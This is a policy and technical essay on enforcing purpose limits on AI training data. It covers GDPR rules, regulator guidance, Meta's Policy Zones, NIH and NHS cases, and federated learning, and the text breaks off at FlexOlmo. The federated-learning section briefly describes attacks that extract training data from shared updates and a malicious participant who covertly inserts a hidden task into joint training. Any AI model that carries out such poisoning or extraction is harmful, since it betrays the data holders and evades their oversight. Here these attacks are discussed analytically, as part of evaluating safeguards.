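# Can purpose limitation on AI training data be technically enforced?

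## What purpose limitation asks of a training run

Purpose limitation is the rule that whoever collects or receives data for a stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. It is a basic principle of European data protection law, and private agreements often contain similar terms. For example, a hospital may lend scans to a company for one diagnostic product, or a publisher may license an archive for one search tool. Artificial intelligence has made such terms harder to police. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, and nobody can read directly from that file which data went into it. The dataset also remains as easy to copy as it was before. Several technical methods are meant to enforce the terms by more than a contract alone. How far they succeed depends on what the rule requires of a training run.

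### The rule and the compatibility test

The best-known version of the rule is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, must have a purpose that is "specified, explicit and legitimate". According to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, this means the controller must set the purpose at the start of the project, make it known and understandable, and keep it within the organisation's tasks. The controller may not then process the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose.

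The GDPR therefore allows some new uses. Unless the people concerned have consented to a new use or a law provides for it, the controller has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The test has five factors: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The GDPR doesn't weight these factors or set a threshold, so two competent lawyers can apply the test to the same facts and disagree.

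### How developers make a general-purpose model

A developer, the organisation that trains the model, builds a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the data, which for a language model is mainly text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to make the actual fragment more likely. The developer repeats this step over trillions of fragments. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

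The next step is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions or to specialise it in medicine. The training mechanism is much the same. Finally, the developer releases the model. It can publish the weights, which anyone can then download, run and fine-tune further, or keep them on its own servers and offer an interface through which customers send questions and get answers.

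Training on a record adjusts a great many weights, none of which is specific to that record, so the developer cannot remove the record from the model as it would delete a row from a table. The developer can also copy the weights and use them as the starting point for its next model, so a dataset can influence a second model without anyone opening the dataset again.

### What the regulators expect

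The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. Its 2024 *Generative AI second call for evidence* treats collecting a repository of scraped data, developing a model, and developing an application on top of that model as separate purposes. In the ICO's view, an organisation must document each purpose separately, even when it does all three itself.

The ICO also addressed the reuse of one dataset for several models, which developers want because training data are expensive to put together. A developer reusing a dataset must consider whether training the new model is compatible with the purpose for which it first collected the data. A key factor is what the people in the data could reasonably have expected when the processing began. If the purposes are incompatible, the developer has to establish a new, separate purpose. The developer carries out the compatibility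 assessment itself, and the ICO does not prohibit training a second model on the same data.

The ICO warned that developers who give a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to show why they need particular data. The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* summarises the replies to its consultation. Developers and some law firms argued that it is hard to be explicit about purpose at the development stage because a model's later uses are open-ended. Some civil society groups went further and argued that nobody can define an explicit purpose at that point. Most respondents accepted that fine-tuning fits the rule more easily, since its purpose is more specific and it involves less data. The ICO kept its position and said it would consider adding worked examples to its guidance.

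The CNIL's guidance is more concrete. If a developer knows the operational use in advance, that use determines the purpose. For example, a developer might use photos of occupied trains to train an algorithm that measures how full trains are. If the developer doesn't know the use, the purpose must name both the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. The CNIL accepts "a large language model" with a list of functions such as answering questions, translating, summarising and classifying text, but rejects "a generative AI model" with no list. It also recommends that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions they have excluded by design.

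This is workable, but it restricts less than it may seem to. The accepted description of a language model would fit almost every chatbot on the market. It also describes a kind of system rather than a single model, so a developer could train five models that all match it. The rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because users choose most of its purposes after training, and the same weights are used to answer both harmless and dangerous questions.

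### The proposed changes to EU law

EU institutions are now negotiating over the GDPR itself. The European Commission tabled its Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, under the procedure set out in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, and it has yet to adopt a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that it should do so in February 2027. In early December 2026, then, the data protection part of the package is still a proposal and the existing GDPR text applies. (A separate part,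 which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July.)

The proposal on research bears most directly on purpose limitation. The GDPR already treats further processing for scientific research as not incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies certain safeguards. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would exempt the controller from the Article 6(4) test in such cases. Much would then depend on the meaning of "scientific research", which the Omnibus would define in the GDPR for the first time (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). The June draft leaves room for research by private companies whose results serve commercial ends. The digital rights network EDRi had objected to the Commission's version in March, warning in *GDPR position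 Omnibus* (2026) that large-scale commercial activity, including AI development, could use exemptions meant for public-interest science. The objection seems serious, because if a second training run counts as research, the main legal obstacle to reusing the data largely disappears.

Other parts of the October position are less relevant here. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new Article 88bis, under which developers could rely on a "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI without consent, after weighing that interest against those of the people concerned. The article would settle the legal basis for training, but not what else a developer may do with the same data. Pseudonymised data, which have had direct identifiers removed, would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. For those data, a developer in that position would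 fall outside the GDPR, including its purpose limitation. If sensitive data end up in a training set by accident, developers would have to delete what they find or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's outputs and out of the hands of third parties.

### One corpus, two claims

Suppose a research institute holds a specialist virology corpus of unpublished papers, laboratory records, and measurements of how particular viruses behave. A developer wants to train a model that helps vaccine researchers. The institute is the data holder, the body that contributes the data and sets the terms of their use. It agrees to let the developer use the corpus for one approved model only, because it worries that a model with extensive knowledge of viruses could also help someone who wants to cause harm.

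Little of this corpus is personal data, so the GDPR hardly applies to it. The purpose limit comes from the agreement between the parties. This limit is stricter than the GDPR's because it names a single model, whereas the GDPR would require only that a new use be compatible with the original purpose. The parties can still follow the CNIL's approach when drafting the agreement by naming the type of system and listing the capabilities they expect and those they want to exclude.

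After training, the institute wants to know whether two claims are true. The approved-use claim is that the developer trained the given model on the data in the agreed way. The no-other-use claim is that nobody trained any other model on the data, directly or through another model.

The approved-use claim is that a single training run produced the finished weights W by applying the agreed procedure P to the corpus D, together with any other data and starting weights the parties agreed on. The developer can keep all of these, and a checker can in principle repeat all or part of the run and compare the results. Repeating the run may be expensive, but it is clear what evidence would settle whether the claim is true.

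The no-other-use claim, by contrast, is universal. It holds only if no unapproved training run took place on any computer that could hold a copy of D or of anything derived from D. This covers the developer's other data centres, cloud accounts and backup drives, as well as contractors' machines and employees' laptops. Derived material includes the approved model's weights, which someone could fine-tune into a different product, and its answers, which someone could use to train another model (a practice called distillation). Copying leaves no mark on the original. A single unapproved run would refute the claim, but thousands of clean inspections would not prove it, because a run could have taken place on a machine nobody inspected.

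Evidence for one claim also does not support the other. A developer could give the institute a valid proof of how it trained the vaccine model, then start an unapproved run on the same corpus that night without invalidating the proof.

The no-other-use claim becomes more manageable only if the institute can show that the corpus was never readable outside a few known machines. It then has to check only those machines and whatever left them. The finished model always leaves in some form, since training it would otherwise serve no purpose. Alternatively, the institute can examine suspect models for traces of the corpus. This can expose a breach, but it cannot clear models that the institute doesn't know about.

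### What a guarantee means against whom

The guarantee the institute needs also depends on whom it is guarding against. The most ordinary risk is an honest but careless developer. An engineer might leave the corpus in shared storage, where another team includes it in the next pretraining run, or a product group might build on the vaccine model without knowing that any terms apply. In this case, a guarantee means that ordinary mistakes are blocked or discovered. Access permissions, file labels, deletion dates and logs can prevent or reveal many of these mistakes because nobody is trying to defeat them, and the developer's own records are reasonable evidence of what happened.

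A developer who wants to break the terms is a much harder case. It owns the computers, employs the administrators and writes the logs, so it can show the institute a tidy record of the approved run while keeping a second copy of the corpus elsewhere. Any guarantee has to hold against the party that operates the machines. Either the developer must never have a readable copy of the corpus, or it must present evidence that it could not have forged. Methods that work well against carelessness may give almost no protection here, and most of the more elaborate technical methods exist for this case.

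An outsider may also copy the corpus or the model, even if the developer has kept every promise. This could be an intruder, a departing employee, or a customer who harvests answers through the interface. Outsiders who never agreed to the stated purpose aren't bound by it, so a guarantee in this case is about security. It means that the outsider cannot get a usable copy, or gets too little to be useful. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them without stealing them, and the institute can no longer control what strangers build on them.

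A contract lets the institute seek a remedy after a breach, provided that it finds out, can prove its case and can reach the developer in court. It gives the institute no claim against an unknown thief. When respondents suggested using contracts to make purposes clear at each stage, the ICO answered that parties who rely on them must ensure the requirements are effective. An audit makes a breach more likely to be discovered, but auditors see only the systems that the developer shows them, on the days when they visit. Contracts and audits work fairly well with careless developers, but mostly act as a deterrent to determined ones. The strength of that deterrent depends on the chance of detection, which may be very small for a copy on an undisclosed machine.

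A technical guarantee means that a given party cannot do a given thing, or cannot do it unnoticed, as long as certain assumptions hold. It might depend on nobody having broken open a particular chip, or on a particular mathematical problem being too hard to solve. It need not depend on the developer's good intentions, which is its main advantage over a promise. But it is also narrower than a promise. A computer can enforce only conditions written in terms it can check, so it cannot decide, as a judge could, whether a use was in the spirit of "vaccine research".

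## Writing the purpose as a rule that can be checked

Before a computer can enforce the virology institute's terms, someone has to rewrite them as conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false. A program can compare a file with an agreed version, look up a name on a list or read a clock. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to replace the purpose, as far as possible, with facts about files, people, machines and dates.

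### From a purpose to testable conditions

Suppose the first draft of the agreement reads: "The developer may use the corpus only to train the vaccine model." A program cannot apply this rule, because the developer could describe almost any training run that way. The institute can instead require a particular configuration file, which sets the model's design and starting weights, and record hashes of that file and the training code. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character. The institute can then encrypt the corpus, list who may receive the key, set when the key expires, and state what may leave the machine at the end.

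| Term in the agreement | Condition a program can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Only model X | The configuration and starting weights match the agreed hashes | What people later do with model X |
| Only the agreed code | The code matches its hash | Whether the code does what the parties believe it does |
| Only named recipients | The requester's credentials are on the list | Whether a recipient passes the data on |
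| Only until 31 December | The key has not expired | Copies that someone decrypted earlier |
| Only test scores may leave | The output has the agreed format and size | Whether the scores reveal part of the corpus |
| Weights deleted at project end | The listed machines no longer hold the file | Copies on other machines |
| Only vaccine research | A named committee has signed off this project | Whether the committee judged correctly |
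| Only beneficial research | None | Almost everything |

The purpose "only model X, weights deleted at project end" can be written fairly well as a checkable rule, although the deletion check covers only the machines on the list and so has the same limitation as the no-other-use claim. "Only beneficial research" can't be written this way, because whether research is beneficial depends on later consequences and on whose interests count. The usual workaround is to let a committee decide and have the program check for the committee's digital signature, so the program enforces the decision even if the committee was wrong.

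Exact conditions can block runs that both parties would have allowed. If an engineer fixes a bug in the training code, for example, the hash changes and the machine blocks the run. A looser condition, such as "any code from the vaccine team", avoids the interruption but allows runs that the institute never considered. In practice the parties need a quick way to approve changes, and whoever approves them can gradually widen the purpose.

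### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta has built a system called Policy Zones to apply purpose limits across its own software. Its engineers had previously relied on checks at individual points, such as an access list that controls who may open a dataset. But once an authorised program has read the data and written a result somewhere else, the list does not protect that result. Somebody has to audit every new copy, and Meta found that this did not scale to millions of datasets.

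Policy Zones uses information flow control, a technique that checks where data go as well as who opens them. In Meta's invented example, staff may use "banana data" for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. An engineer labels the relevant database BANANA_DATA and links the label to a rule listing the allowed purposes. When a web request loads data from that database, Policy Zones flags a violation because nobody has declared what the request is for. The engineer gives the request the same label, which creates a "zone" around it. Policy Zones then checks everywhere the request sends data and flags two logs outside the zone. The engineer labels one log, which brings it under the same restrictions, and deletes the code that writes banana data to the other.

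So far the software has only recorded violations. The engineer then switches it to enforcement. If a colleague later adds code that would write banana data outside the zone, the software blocks the write while the program is running.

Meta applies the same logic in its data warehouse, which supplies its analytics and AI training. Jobs there mostly arrive as queries in SQL, a database language. According to a second account from Meta, a parser works out which tables each query reads and writes, and how it transforms the data in between. Another service compares the labels on the source tables with the job's purpose and the labels on the destination. If the data flow passes this check, the service issues a cryptographically signed token, which travels with the job to the service that opens the tables. The governing principle is that restrictions on derived data must be at least as strict as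 those on the source.

Applied literally, that principle would soon put a label on nearly everything. A table of daily message totals would inherit the restrictions on the messaging records behind it, as would any report that drew on the table. Engineers call this label creep. Meta's remedy is reclassification, an authorised decision that a particular output need not carry the label. The permitted grounds vary by label and can include a privacy-preserving calculation or a review by human experts. Meta controls these decisions through safeguards separate from Policy Zones, so the automatic check is reliable only if people approve the right reclassifications.

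According to Meta, the warehouse version controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and performs trillions of user consent checks an hour. Reaching this scale took years. Meeting a complex requirement can take hundreds or even thousands of engineers, and the early flow checks used so much computing power that Meta had to make them ten times as efficient.

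In the June 2025 talk *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, the Meta engineer Diana Marsala described three early designs that had seemed sound and had let Meta build faster, but later needed to be redesigned. One passed policies along automatically from service to service. Another used a single policy for every privacy requirement. The third ran all the checks on the server side of each data store, at a single point for every program that called it.

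Meta's written accounts help explain why putting too much into one policy causes trouble. When data subject to several requirements was combined, the labels conflicted in ways that engineers struggled to resolve. Meta's first rule language could also express fine distinctions, but engineers could not work out why the software had blocked them. Meta switched to flat, readable labels and moved the fine distinctions into reclassification, which left part of the detail to human judgement. This seems to me the most instructive part for anyone drafting a purpose limit, because even a company with full control of its own systems found detailed rules too hard to operate.

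The parser also cannot follow the code that some jobs run, so for these Meta falls back on keeping the data physically separate. Lucas Waye (2025), another Meta engineer, listed translating high-level privacy restrictions into code among the main challenges in his talk *Policy Zones*, along with keeping labels consistent across very different systems.

Policy Zones also runs on Meta's machines under the control of Meta's staff. That suits a company trying to stop its own engineers from making mistakes, but an outside institute that lent data to Meta would have to trust Meta's labels, reclassifications and logs.

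### What happens to the label in training

Meta extends the labels to models. Its example is a spam filter trained on messaging metadata, such as delivery times. Each training job belongs to a "model type", which records the model's business purpose and can carry a label like MESSAGING_DATA. A job that reads labelled data takes on the label, and so does everything it writes, including temporary tables and the finished model. If an engineer later loads the stored model as the starting point for another, the software can infer the label from the first model and pass it to the second. Within Meta, the system therefore addresses the use of data through another model, which is one of the harder parts of the no-other-use claim.

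The check applies to a job's inputs and outputs as a whole, not to individual records or weights. Engineers can also override the label that the software infers. More fundamentally, the label is an entry in Meta's storage system, so it is not copied along with the weights when they are moved to an outside computer. Neither of Meta's accounts describes a control on weights that leave its systems.

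Reclassification is also difficult. A spam filter is useful only if its verdicts reach other software, so someone must decide whether those verdicts still count as messaging data. The same decision arises for a model's weights. One engineer might regard them as a summary that no longer contains individual records, while another might point out that models sometimes memorise records and reproduce them. Meta mentions differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one record can change a result, as one possible ground for dropping a label. Without a bound of this kind, there is no agreed test for when training has turned restricted data into unrestricted data.

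### The NIH rule on genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has answered that last question for human genomic data. It gives approved researchers access to the data under an agreement that forbids them to share it or anything derived from it. In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classed generative AI models trained on the data, including their parameters (weights), as derived data.

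Researchers therefore may not share such a model except with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they may not keep it after the project closes. They may still train models if NIH has approved that use, and they can apply to renew an expiring project to keep using a model. NIH also forbids them to enter the records into public AI tools such as chatbots.

These terms are unusually easy to check because approved users are on a list and each project has a closing date. Nobody has to decide whether a genomic model is beneficial, or what its purpose is beyond the approved project. But the notice is an instruction to researchers, not a technical barrier, and a researcher could break the rule by keeping a copy of the weights on a private drive without triggering any alert. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, has recommended that NIH monitor more actively whether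 researchers comply with its data management and security measures.

NIH limited the sharing and keeping of models mainly because it worried that they could leak genomic data. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published in May, described the limits as a temporary pause and asked which techniques could stop a model from memorising and revealing such data. NIH took replies until mid-July and said that it intended to issue guidance on how researchers could keep and share models. Because the rule is mainly aimed at leakage, it is weaker as a purpose limit than it looks. If a technique could show that a model reveals nothing about any individual, the stated reason for restricting the model would no longer apply, even if someone wanted to use it for a purpose that the people in the dataset had never agreed to.

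In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data, with comments due by 18 March 2026. The draft lists the types of human data that need protection, from genomes to face scans. It would require repositories to review each request in advance and verify the requester's identity. It sets no rule for trained AI models, so it did not supply the promised guidance. The March 2025 restrictions were to apply until that guidance came.

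The draft does address a closely related problem. An imputation server fills in missing parts of a user's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel, which the server's operators may have built from controlled records. Outsiders can query the server without seeing those records, much as customers query a model. NIH does not currently let researchers build their own servers, but it asked whether it should, provided that they protect the panel against disclosure and known attacks, meet NIH security standards, and have a federal agency fund or operate the server. The same approach would be workable for models, since it keeps the derived product under supervision while letting others use it.

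The draft would offer little to the virology institute because NIH proposes to limit its genomic data sharing policy to human data, which would exclude viral genomes.

### Foresight

NIH tries to restrict derived models to approved people. England's health service went further and kept both the data and the model inside one controlled facility, but a dispute about purpose still stopped the project.

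Foresight is a model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next words. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the dataset contains more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers trained the model in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a trusted research environment where researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. The trained model also had to stay inside. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

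Some of the records came from GPs (family doctors), and NHS England had collected these under a legal direction that covered only Covid-19 purposes. King's College London's launch announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (May 2025), nevertheless described much wider aims, including predicting hospitalisations, heart attacks and new diagnoses, and moving healthcare towards prevention. It also described the model as "currently restricted to COVID-related research" and noted that the team was exploring how to widen the scope.

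Within a month, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs (RCGP) objected that it had not known that the Covid-19 data were being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. The RCGP wanted assurance that the data weren't "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reported on 4 June that NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

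NHS England's defence was largely that only approved researchers had worked on the data, nobody could reach the environment from outside, and staff checked any results before release. It also cited a data-sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. According to *NHS* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, the GP group had advised on the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and a separate independent group last reviewed it in November 2022. Individual projects under the agreement then needed approval from a board of the research consortium, on which NHS England's representative had a veto.

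Foresight began only in 2023, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential. If that is right, the GP group had reviewed the umbrella agreement long before anyone proposed the model. Citing NHS England's minutes, the complaint adds that NHS England ended the board's power to approve new projects when it suspended Foresight. Pending projects went instead to NHS England's own advisory group, which at first declined to support most of them.

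The outcome is only partly public. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) notes that the investigation report seems not to be available, and ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it. The fullest account of the findings is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a group openly hostile to the project. By this account, the ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid-19 project. It also decided that the data controller was NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, the charity whose centre had arranged access. That decision removed the basis of the complaint. But medConfidential also reports a finding that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. Without the report, it's hard to say how the ICO reconciled these points, or how closely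 it examined the purpose.

The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say that before losing access they had trained several versions of the model, including on the full dataset, and had predicted "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". They had not yet asked to take any results out. More than a year after the pause, medConfidential said the project was still paused and that nobody had submitted it for the normal approval.

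Meanwhile, the government has changed the permitted purposes of the GP data. New directions have bound NHS England since 10 February 2026, according to its *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*. They allow the data to be used for approved studies whose participants have consented, which NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* calls "a new purpose for using data which is already being collected". That purpose would not obviously cover a model trained on data from nearly the whole population, most of whom never joined a study.

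The secure environment appears to have contained the records and the weights, since no published account suggests that either escaped. NHS England could therefore stop the project by closing access. If the researchers had published the weights in May 2025, a pause in June would have achieved very little. But the environment could not determine whether "Covid-19 purposes" included a general predictor of illness. Almost any health event since 2020 might count as an indirect outcome of the pandemic, yet a reasonable GP could still regard predicting heart attacks as a different purpose. Software like Policy Zones would not have helped much, because the data would have carried a Covid-19 label, the researchers would have declared a Covid-19 purpose, and the check would have passed.

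### Purpose limits on the model itself

Data protection law mostly regulates what a controller does with personal data. Much of the difficulty in these cases arises because a model can outlast the project that produced it. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have proposed regulating the model itself. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and a companion paper, they argue that whoever trains a model should have to define its purpose, and that the law should then restrict the model's use to that purpose.

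Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier start from a gap in the GDPR. A model trained on personal data often counts as anonymous, and the GDPR's purpose limit then doesn't apply to it. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect depression from patients' voices, and an insurer later obtains the weights and uses them to screen applicants. The insurer never touches a patient's record, and the applicants it rejects were never in the dataset, so protecting the patients' privacy does not help the applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard possession of such models as a source of power over the public, and they want the law to intervene before harm occurs. The secondary uses that worry them include risk scoring by insurers and the screening of job applicants.

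Unlike the agreements discussed so far, a statutory duty on models could bind anyone who uses them, including an insurer that isn't party to the hospital's contract with its developer. It would also protect people outside the training data, whom the NIH rule doesn't cover because NIH is concerned with what a model might reveal about the people in that data.

The proposal works best for narrow models. An inspector can compare a purpose such as "Detect depression in patients referred to this clinic" with an actual deployment. For a general-purpose language model, the stated purpose would again be as broad as the descriptions the CNIL accepts, which fit almost any chatbot. Requiring a narrower declaration would effectively forbid general-purpose models, or at least mean licensing their uses one by one.

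Such a rule would also hinder useful research. A team that wanted to adapt a model for one cancer to a rarer one would need new permission, even though the new use might help patients and harm nobody. A compatibility test like the GDPR's would ease this problem, but it would bring back disagreements over what counts as compatible.

Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. The law could require a purpose statement to accompany the weights, but anyone can copy the weights without the statement. An inspector would have to find the insurer's screening system, establish which model it runs, and trace that model to the hospital, though someone may have fine-tuned it since. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can at least record who uses it and for what declared purpose. Once the weights are public, a purpose limit mainly restrains organisations that fear being caught.

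## Training without handing over the data

Labels and licences govern data that the developer already has. In federated learning, the data stays with its holders, who receive the model, train it on their own machines and send back only the changes to its weights. Google researchers proposed the method in 2016, and an early application was word prediction on phone keyboards.

### One round of federated learning

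Suppose two laboratories with similar records join the virology institute, and the three agree to train the vaccine model together. The developer runs a central server that holds the current weights. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The server sends the current weights to the three data holders.
2. Each holder trains the model on its own data for an agreed number of steps, which gives it a slightly different set of weights.
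3. Each holder sends back an update, meaning its new weights minus the weights it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the old weights.

With K holders, whose updates are u₁ to u_K, the rule for the last step is:

new weights = old weights + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K) / K

For example, one weight might start the round at 0.50. Local training changes it to 0.56 at the institute, 0.53 at laboratory B and 0.44 at laboratory C, so the updates are +0.06, +0.03 and −0.06. Their average is +0.01, so the new weight is 0.51. The server does the same for every other weight, then starts the next round.

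Many systems give more influence to holders with more data. If the institute had 6,000 records, B had 3,000 and C had 1,000, the weighted average of the updates would be +0.039 and the new weight 0.539. The result would mostly reflect the institute's data.

### Secure aggregation

A single holder's update depends only on that holder's data, so it can reveal information about that data. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. In a common version, each pair of holders agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One holder adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. In the example, the masks might be 5.20 for the institute and B, −1.70 for the institute and C, and 3.10 for B and C.

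| Holder | Update | Masks | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | +0.06 | +5.20 − 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Laboratory B | +0.03 | −5.20 + 3.10 | −2.07 |
| Laboratory C | −0.06 | +1.70 − 3.10 | −1.46 |
| Sum | +0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

The masks cancel, so the server still gets the correct sum and divides it by three. Real systems generate the masks so that the server can learn nothing from a masked number alone.

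The sum is not secret. If B and C pool their updates, they can subtract these from the sum and recover the institute's update. The protection is therefore weak in a small group whose members might collude, and a consortium of specialist laboratories is likely to be small. Secure aggregation also does not hide the model that the round produces.

### What the data holder controls

The main benefit is that the raw data stay with the institute. The developer has no readable copy, so its engineers cannot add the corpus to the next pretraining run by mistake, and it cannot secretly keep the data. It is also easier to check that the corpus was not directly used for anything else, because only the institute's machines can read it.

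The institute can also refuse further rounds if the project changes direction, because training on its corpus requires its computers. But this does not undo earlier rounds. *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning* (Truong, Sun and colleagues, 2020) notes that the only way to literally delete a participant's contribution is to retrain the model without it from the round in which that participant joined.

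This control requires substantial hardware. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for pretraining language models by federated learning. It assumes that each participant has at least one powerful AI chip, enough memory to train the full model, and an internet connection averaging 2.5 gigabits per second. A large company could easily meet those conditions, but many hospitals and archives could not.

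The institute has no such control over the combined model. Whoever receives it has an ordinary file of weights, and can fine-tune it, sell it or build another product from it. Federated learning also increases the number of copies, because the server sends the current weights to every participant in every round. Laboratories B and C would each end up with a nearly finished vaccine model. If the institute worries mainly about what a model could teach someone about viruses, this may be worse than training at a single site. Federated learning helps prevent unapproved training on the corpus, but it doesn't help prevent further unapproved training of the approved model.

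### The claim that this satisfies purpose limitation

Truong and colleagues reviewed federated learning against GDPR requirements. They concluded that federated systems "fully satisfy" purpose limitation if they include sufficient safeguards, such as secure aggregation and differential privacy. They reason that the server combines the updates only to improve the shared model, and cannot extract one participant's update for another use.

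That is a fair argument about the updates. But the protected purpose, "updating the global model", is hardly narrower than "developing a generative AI model", the wording that the ICO warned developers against. It doesn't specify what the global model is for. Elsewhere in the survey, Truong and colleagues treat the finished model as anonymous information that the service provider may share with third parties. An insurer could therefore obtain a depression detector that hospitals had trained together, the kind of reuse that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to prevent.

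Truong and colleagues also warn that a malicious service provider or participant can insert a hidden task into the training, so that the other participants unknowingly help to train a model for an unauthorised purpose. Secure aggregation makes this harder to detect because the server cannot inspect individual updates. In 2020 they knew of no server-side solution, and they accepted that this kept federated systems from complying fully.

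The caveat removes much of the original claim. A safeguard that protects the holders' privacy also hides evidence needed to check the purpose. For the institute, the claim is true only in a narrow sense. The developer cannot easily repurpose the institute's individual updates, but it can still repurpose the model.

### What updates can reveal

An update can disclose some of what is in the raw data. Truong and colleagues cite several published attacks that extracted personal information from the weights participants exchange, and conclude that keeping data on local machines does not guarantee privacy. Hitaj and colleagues carried out one of these attacks as an ordinary participant, without controlling the server. Secure aggregation is unlikely to help much in that case, because every participant still receives the combined model.

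Participants can reduce the leakage by adding noise to their updates, but this lowers accuracy, and the protection depends on how much noise they add and where. Hitaj and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the noise was meant to hide single data points, but that noise hiding a participant's whole dataset could stop it. The institute should therefore treat its updates as sensitive material derived from the corpus, much as NIH treats models trained on its genomic records.

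### Pretraining across many sites

Federated learning began with small models, and pretraining a language model is far more demanding. Chips in one data centre normally exchange results after every training step, which is too slow over the internet. The usual remedy is to let each site take many steps between exchanges. Sani and colleagues used this method to cut communication by a factor of 64 to 512, and trained models of up to 7 billion weights. Their models reached a lower perplexity than centrally trained ones, meaning they were less uncertain about the next fragment of text. The researchers credit this partly to using small batches of data with high learning rates, which made their central training runs fail. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the training settings rather than from federation.

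Federated training can produce worse results when the holders' data differ. *GradualDiff-Fed* (2025) reports a perplexity of 15.36 with central training, 16.78 with federated training and 19.20 on average when each participant trained alone. It attributes the gap between federated and central training to differences in the participants' data. Still, a data holder that cannot pool its data may care more that the federated model did clearly better than training alone.

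The largest runs come from related work that spreads the computing over many sites but does not keep anyone's data private. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports training a model of 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (text fragments) over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Two earlier projects, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion weights, up to 14 sites) and Consilience (40 billion weights), admitted only approved participants.

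Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's centrally trained LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, it scored lower than LLaMA-2, 80.6% to 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the two models were trained on different data and LLaMA-2 was trained on nearly twice as much. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 does not put internet-wide training at the frontier.

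The participants in that run downloaded public web text. To detect cheating, a validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model more on their assigned data than on other data. This check required samples of the assigned data, so it would not work for a corpus that its holder refuses to show anyone.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison with central training at scale. It split training among eight groups of chips that exchanged weights without waiting for one another. The method matched central training for models of up to 9 billion weights. For a model of 5 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens, the average text score was 69.8, compared with 70.1 for central training, and the average vision score was 58.8, compared with 58.7. Google ran all eight groups itself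 and mainly wanted to keep training going when hardware failed.

Some research on federated pretraining in the stricter sense still used very small models in 2026. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, from July that year, compares federated models with only 16 million weights. Slow connections no longer seem to be the main obstacle to training a fairly large model across many sites. There is much less evidence on training across separate owners whose data is closed and dissimilar, which is the institute's situation.

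### FlexOlmo

Federated averaging blends every data holder's contribution into the same weights, so nobody can remove one later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that keeps the contributions separate. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, led the project.

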